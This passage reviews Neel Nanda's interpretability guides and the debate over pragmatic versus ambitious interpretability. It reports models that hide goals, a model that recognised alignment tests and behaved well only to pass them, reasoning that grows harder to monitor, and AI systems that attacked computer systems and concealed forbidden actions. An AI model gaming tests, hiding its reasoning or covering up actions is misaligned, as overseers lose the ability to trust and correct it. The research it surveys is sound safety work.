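The worry about the random vector is realistic. RMU is a method for making models forget dangerous knowledge. Its inventors thought it worked by using a meaningful direction, but later researchers found that a random vector did just as well, because the vector's size was what broke the model.

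Predictions can mislead too. Nanda once predicted which algorithm a small network would learn, and felt very confident when the key evidence later fitted. Follow-up work found that the network was using a different algorithm. He therefore prefers several different kinds of evidence to many similar experiments. In exploratory work, he also distrusts any result with a p-value above 0.001. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect. He cites a review of 103 attempts to replicate psychology findings, in which 74% of those with p-values up to 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of those between 0.005 and 0.05.

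Exciting results deserve more doubt than dull ones. Nanda's reason is that most true results aren't exciting, but a fair number of false ones are. To put made-up numbers on this, imagine 50 true findings and 50 false ones, of which 5 true and 15 false look exciting. A finding picked at random has a 50% chance of being true, but an exciting one has only a 25% chance:

5 / (5 + 15) = 25%

Suppose a good test passes 90% of true findings and 10% of false ones. Of the exciting findings, 4.5 true and 1.5 false would pass on average, which raises the chance that a passing one is true to 75%. Passing a second, independent test would raise it to about 96%. Running almost the same test twice would add much less, since whatever let a false finding pass the first time would probably let it pass again.

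### Research taste

Nanda uses "research taste" for the intuitions and judgement that guide a researcher whenever the right decision isn't obvious. People usually mean the choice of problem, but he includes smaller decisions, such as whether an odd result deserves another day's work. He splits it into three parts, all of which played a role in the Othello project:

- Intuition is the quick feeling that something is promising, boring or suspicious. Nanda felt that Li's methods were "too" powerful.
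- A conceptual framework is the knowledge that lets a researcher explain a feeling or overrule it. He knew why a network built from matrix multiplications would tend to store features as directions.
- The strategic picture is a sense of which problems matter and what others have tried. He could see that a truly non-linear representation would be bad news for the field.

The May 2025 post *My Research Process: Understanding and Cultivating Research Taste* lists conviction, which helps people persist through setbacks, as a fourth part of taste. By September Nanda had dropped it from the list in the guide. In both texts he warns that people usually become confident in their ideas well before the ideas are any good. He thinks it's often useful to pursue one or two such ideas and watch them fail.

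Research taste develops slowly because research provides so little feedback, so Nanda's exercises aim to provide more. A learner can read a paper's introduction, predict the methods and main results, and then compare. Those with a mentor can predict the mentor's answers before each meeting and ask about any surprises. To practise having ideas, they can spend an hour writing down at least 20, rate each out of 10, and only then look at the mentor's ratings. Nanda acknowledges that the exercise with papers is imperfect because journals and conferences mostly publish successes and many papers are flawed. Learners who get better at predicting results may partly be learning what gets published.

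Nanda ended the post on taste by promising another on choosing a problem, but the fourth post in the sequence *How I Think About My Research Process* is about writing papers. The guide has a short section on generating ideas, but the materials still cover choosing a problem, the slowest skill to learn, in less detail than writing.

### Writing the paper

Nanda thinks a paper should make one to three specific claims, give strong evidence for each, and explain why anyone should care. Readers will remember a few sentences at most, so the author should decide which ones.

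Nanda uses his own paper on grokking as an example. Its first claim is that he fully reverse engineered a tiny transformer trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The evidence comes from the weights, activations and interventions. The second claim is that the circuit for addition forms gradually, well before the network suddenly starts getting new examples right. He supports this with measurements that track the circuit during training. The motivation was that grokking had surprised many people and turned out to be less sudden than it looked.

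A claim that something can happen needs only one trustworthy example, while a claim that it generally happens needs evidence from many models or settings. Authors also need to make clear what is new. In the Othello work, Nanda had to avoid taking credit for Li's discovery that the model tracks the board.

Nanda recommends writing in stages, from a few bullet points to an outline of the introduction, an outline of the whole paper, and then figures and prose. A mentor can comment on bullet points much faster than on eight dense pages. He suggests, only half joking, spending about equal time on the abstract, the introduction, the figures and the rest of the paper combined, because far more people read the early parts. He tells his trainees to start a month before a conference deadline, since they often notice missing experiments only when they write.

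The advice suits an established researcher slightly better than a beginner. Nanda values careful replications and negative results, but admits that many reviewers don't. He also admits that he is lucky not to depend on reviewers' approval. A newcomer who needs a published paper to get a job may have to care more about what reviewers like.

### Do AI agents change the order?

AI agents can now do much of the work at the fast end of Nanda's list. By September 2025, one of his trainees had built a working agent in a day to look for differences between models, and Tigges and colleagues later had agents describe each neuron they studied. Carlini, in *How to win a best paper award*, calls good taste in problems the most important skill for high-impact research. A beginner might reasonably ask why they should start with the skills that agents are taking over.

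Nanda's texts suggest that he ordered the skills by how fast people can learn them, not by how much they matter. He considers it rare and very valuable to be able to have great ideas and carry them through. But people develop the judgement this requires by seeing the results of many experiments, and they need enough technical understanding to interpret those results. All of this is compatible with using AI, which he credited in 2025 with a good part of his trainees' recent improvement.

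He also expected deep engineering skill, such as finding one's way around a large codebase, to be much harder to automate than hacking together an experiment. Someone also has to notice when an agent makes a mistake, which is hard for a person who has never debugged an experiment. Interpreting results is therefore still worth learning early, even if writing plotting code no longer is.

However, Nanda's argument depends on how long feedback takes, and agents shorten that time. If an agent can finish a five-day project in an afternoon, the learner finds out the same day whether the idea worked and can test several more that week. So beginners should probably start choosing some of their own problems earlier than the 2025 guide suggests. They can write down what they expect before the agent starts, read the raw data when it finishes, and rerun the key experiment themselves. They will still wait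 months to learn whether other researchers find the result useful.

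## Mentoring, choice of problems and effect on the field

The free materials prepare people to do a small project alone. Nanda thinks finding a mentor should then be a major priority. He runs a stream of MATS, a mentoring programme in which people typically work full-time for several months, write a paper and check in with a more experienced researcher every week. Applicants to his stream do a research project that takes about a weekend, roughly as long as the short projects in the 2025 guide, so someone who has followed the guide has already practised for it.

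Nanda says that scholars who are completely new to interpretability often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months. But places in his MATS stream are hard to get, so most learners will need to find a mentor another way. *How to Properly Reject AI Safety Fellowship Applicants* lists MATS and Nanda's stream separately, both in the most competitive tier of technical programmes, though it describes its tier placements as "somewhat vibes based".

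### What a mentor does, and how to find one

When Nanda started supervising, he was very surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made. A mentor can give a beginner an idea to work on, point out the standard baselines and find flaws the researcher is too close to the work to notice. He considers pushing his scholars to abandon failing projects one of the most valuable things he does for them. Someone who has spent a month on an idea will find it hard to drop, and a mentor has less to lose by saying it isn't working. He also warns that many mentors aren't great researchers.

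Nanda thinks most people who send cold emails write to the wrong person. Famous researchers have little time, and he answers every request for mentorship by telling the sender to apply to MATS. He suggests writing to a paper's first author, who usually did most of the work, rather than the senior researcher listed last. People who recently joined his team or finished MATS are also good choices.

Nanda advises newcomers who email a potential mentor to ask first for a conversation about one of the mentor's papers, since agreeing to mentor a stranger is a big commitment. He suggests opening with the most impressive facts about the sender and including a question the recipient can answer quickly, because he himself either replies to an email immediately or never looks at it again. Linking to an experiment that builds on the recipient's work helps most, because running one still takes some effort,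 while a language model can write an intelligent compliment in seconds.

### Jobs and PhDs

Nanda describes hiring as a bet in which managers have little information and applicants all want to look perfect. Managers therefore look for evidence that is hard to fake, and the best evidence is good public research. He says it doesn't matter whether someone did the work in a prestigious PhD programme or alone.

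References are less useful because, in Nanda's view, referees routinely exaggerate, especially in the US. A manager can rely on a reference only if they know the referee or understand the local habits. This is partly why programmes like MATS help people get jobs, since the mentors often know the people hiring. An equally good researcher without those connections has to prove more in public.

Weak engineering is one of the most common reasons Nanda's team turns down promising researchers. The 2025 guide prepares people for independent research. That is often enough for an academic lab, but most companies expect researchers to work in a large codebase that hundreds of others are changing. Nanda admits he has no great advice on learning this, apart from working in bigger codebases and programming alongside someone experienced.

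Nanda doesn't have a PhD and thinks his career would have been far less successful if he had tried to get one. He says PhD students get a lot of autonomy, can spend years on a topic no company would fund, and learn to set their own research agenda. The drawbacks he lists are the four to six years it takes, the low pay, the pressure to publish and the risk of a bad supervisor. He thinks the differences between individual supervisors and managers matter more than the difference between academia and industry. He advises applicants to talk to a supervisor's current students in private, and to choose a supervisor who has time for them over the most famous one.

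Nanda also tells PhD students to look seriously at other opportunities at least every six months and to be willing to leave. He argues that if the purpose of a PhD is to learn, there is no reason to expect the best time to leave to be graduation. This argument works for someone who only wants the training, but it is weaker for someone who will need the degree, for example to become a professor.

### Three fads

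Nanda doesn't want beginners to worry about novelty during their first throwaway projects. Once they move on to longer ones, he warns them about lines of research that were popular for a year or so and then ran into their limits, since a newcomer reading old papers may not realise that the field has moved on. He names three such lines of research, and his own earlier work or teaching contributed to all of them.

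Nanda no longer recommends research on toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, a category that includes his own work on grokking. He thinks researchers have now established that such models are sometimes interpretable, and he doubts that more detailed findings will carry over to real language models. The models may still be good practice for a weekend.

The glossary's example of John, Mary and the bottle of milk comes from work on finding circuits by intervention. Nanda objects that this work didn't really have a next step. The attention heads and layers that researchers picked out often had no single clear meaning, so a diagram of which ones mattered didn't lead to a deeper explanation. He still teaches activation patching as an essential technique, but a new paper now has to use a circuit to show something that isn't obvious about the model.

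Nanda makes an exception for attribution graphs. To build one, researchers replace parts of the model with transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate a layer. They then trace how the transcoders' more interpretable units affect each other and the output. This makes the parts of the graph more meaningful, although the graph describes an approximation of the model.

Nanda discourages incremental work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which he expects to be his most controversial choice. He means papers that slightly improve an SAE's design or apply one to a new task just to see what happens, including some of his own. He still encourages substantially different ways of breaking activations into parts, and the use of SAEs for exploration when the researcher doesn't know what to look for.

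*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains what went wrong when the DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations at a given level of sparsity. Nobody knew how low the error needed to be or what reaching that level would make possible, even though lower error looked like progress. The team learned more from practical tests, which showed that its prediction that classifiers built on a few SAE features would hold up better on unfamiliar data was mostly false. SAEs did help researchers discover things they weren't looking for, such as a model's internal representation of whether it can recall facts about a person.

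### What to work on instead

The 2025 guide's recommendations mostly involve behaviour that would matter outside a laboratory. One is the auditing game, in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, then asked several teams to find it, some with interpretability tools and some without. Teams with the tools came first and third, and a team without them came second. Nanda calls the result a bit ambiguous but loves the format because there is a right answer.

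Another is emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general. One group traced this to SAE features associated with film villains. Nanda and his collaborators found that the model could have learned only the narrow behaviour, but that this solution was in some sense less efficient and less stable.

He also thinks the field neglects reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Most interpretability techniques study a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. A reasoning model may do thousands of these and picks each token partly at random. Researchers can instead delete a sentence from the reasoning, let the model continue from there many times, and see how often the final answer changes, all without looking inside the model. If a model were right in 90 of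 100 runs with the sentence and 40 of 100 without it, for example, the sentence would probably have mattered.

### The argument for pragmatic interpretability

By July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda had given up hoping that researchers would fully reverse engineer AI models. In December his team argued for a different approach, using a recent example from Anthropic.

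When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. A team led by Jack Lindsey made a steering vector for this awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations, which raised the rate to about 8%. The method resembles the guide's happiness exercise, but the best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, while the exercise uses 32 of each kind. It also worked at least as well as SAEs, which had been researched for years.

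The DeepMind team generalises from this example in three steps:

1. Choose a "North Star", a goal that would help make advanced AI safe. Here, it is to stop models from acting differently when someone tests them.
2. Find a proxy task that measures progress on today's models. Here, it is to suppress the behaviour in a model that already shows it.
3. Try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes or steering, and develop new ones only if those fail.

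Researchers may also start from curiosity, but the team suggests they spend no more than about two weeks exploring before they find a task that tests what they learned.

A proxy can mislead researchers. For example, a lie detector that only flags a model when it writes "I should lie now" would do well on an easy benchmark but miss a model that lies more carefully. The Sonnet result has a similar problem, because steering can damage a model in other ways. Researchers have to show that the extra misbehaviour appeared because the model stopped recognising the test, not because the vector caused it directly.

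The team calls ambitious reverse engineering one bet among several and doesn't say it should stop, but claims that an additional researcher would probably do more good with a practical task. That is milder than the 2025 guide, in which Nanda wrote that completely reverse engineering a model "seems basically doomed". He thinks models have some understandable high-level structure, plus a very long tail of minor heuristics that researchers can often ignore, but not if they want guarantees.

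### The case for ambition

Leo Gao replied by defending what he called an ambitious vision. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* describes this side as aiming for a full bottom-up understanding of neural networks, and takes a position between it and the pragmatic side. It credits the pragmatic side with recognising that research needs to be grounded in real behaviour and data, but finds something missing in both approaches.

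Safety is a good reason to be ambitious in interpretability. According to the summary of Wiblin's interview, picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people muddle through if they combine interpretability with other methods. That covers about 81% overall, which might be plenty if the gaps were random. But a model that had learned to hide its intentions could have its most important concepts in the other 19%.

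*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different objection, that the pragmatic approach judges interpretability against methods that take less work because they don't look inside the model. Projects then survive if they beat a baseline, whether or not anyone understands the model better. The DeepMind team answers that a task can measure understanding, as an auditing game does. This is a good answer for questions that researchers already know to ask. But a team can win an auditing game by finding the planted goal without learning whether the model has others.

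In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for how they will help. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories, and might have done worse if they had considered only projects that would produce useful results within ten years. These examples are persuasive partly because people remember the curious scientists who succeeded more than those who didn't. Still, they suggest that a field should keep some people on long projects, even if most beginners are better off with faster feedback.

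Cammarata's work on neurons challenges the team's pessimism more directly. The team listed superposition and the errors of SAEs among the obstacles to full reverse engineering. If he is right that researchers can study a network's own neurons, they don't need a second network to approximate the first, which removes the SAE errors. Other obstacles remain. For instance, when researchers disable one component, later ones may compensate, which makes it hard to tell what the first one did. Still, the ambitious side has attracted interest at OpenAI. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that the company's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire.

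### Anthropic changes its priorities too

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic. The team had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but over the previous year it had moved substantially towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators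 want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time, which is a natural question for interpretability.

Anthropic's team still does basic science, studying how models think and how they generalise from training. But the change strengthens the case for Nanda's advice to beginners, because the company most associated with the ambitious programme now also puts more weight on near-term uses. It is weaker evidence of his influence, since Lindsey's reasons come from recent models and incidents.

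### What the materials did for the field

McDougall's tutorials, Bailey's spreadsheet and Wong's extension of the Othello work show that people use the materials. Nanda's MATS stream has also produced published research, including the study of Othello-GPT's heuristics.

Nanda's later ideas have also spread under the name he gave them, pragmatic interpretability. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists it as a separate research agenda and estimates that 30 to 60 people work on it full-time. The review names Nanda, the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among others, so the agenda is much broader than Nanda's team.

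It is harder to tell how many people became researchers because of him. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go* presents a dataset of more than 600 former fellows, over 200 of them from MATS, but leaves open how many still work in AI safety one, two or three years later. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, collected the projects and mentor streams that MATS and three other programmes advertised, and labelled them by topic in December 2026. Counting these topics measures what mentors want to supervise, but can't show whether applicants chose interpretability because of Nanda's guides, or whether mentors would have offered the same projects without them.

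The success of Nanda's scholars is hard to attribute to his mentoring. He selects people partly for a good weekend project, so many of them would probably have done well elsewhere. Comparing them with all rejected applicants would exaggerate his effect. A better study would compare those who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed, since the two groups should have been about equally good when they applied. That comparison isn't possible for his free guides, because nobody decides who reads them, and the people who finish a month of exercises are unusually motivated.

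While Nanda was writing, researchers also got better software, more open models and more places to apply for funding. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which covers 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, finds that money and research attention rarely move together and one tends to follow the other by years. A rise in interpretability research soon after one of his guides could therefore be a delayed result of something else. His materials very likely made entering the field faster and less confusing, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the field's growth they caused.

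### Too many people, and too much Nanda?

If the materials did bring in many people, some of them might have been more useful elsewhere. *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline Is Over-Optimised* argues that almost all entry programmes target researchers, although there is broad agreement that research isn't the most neglected career in AI safety. Within research, Nanda himself thinks interpretability gets too much attention relative to some other areas. The 2025 guide lists AI control and scalable oversight as areas that seem neglected in comparison. AI control aims to prevent harm even from a model that can't be trusted, and scalable oversight aims to help people supervise work they can't easily check.

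How much harm this does depends on what readers would have done otherwise. Safety research gains from recruiting someone who would have built advertising software, but may lose if that person would have worked on AI control. Nanda's pragmatic turn also reduces the problem, because people with interpretability skills can now work on audits, monitoring and other safety questions without changing field. But the guide has one short paragraph on other areas and many thousands of words on interpretability. A reader who hasn't chosen a field would do better to compare several before spending a month on the exercises.

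The other worry is that beginners will copy one person's opinions, and Nanda's change quickly. In July 2024 he stopped recommending his list of open problems, partly because it didn't discuss SAEs. Fourteen months later he called incremental work on SAEs a fad. A student who started an SAE project because of his 2024 advice could have only just finished it by then.

Nanda does a lot to limit this. He dates his advice, calls it highly opinionated and explains how he changed his mind. He tells readers to pursue a direction they believe in even if he has criticised it. He also warns that a famous co-author doesn't make a paper trustworthy, and expects that at least one of his own papers from the previous year or two is substantially false. But beginners are the least able to judge when an expert is wrong. Before committing to a long project, they should look for the best recent argument against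 his advice. On reverse engineering, for example, they could read Cammarata's essay alongside the guide.
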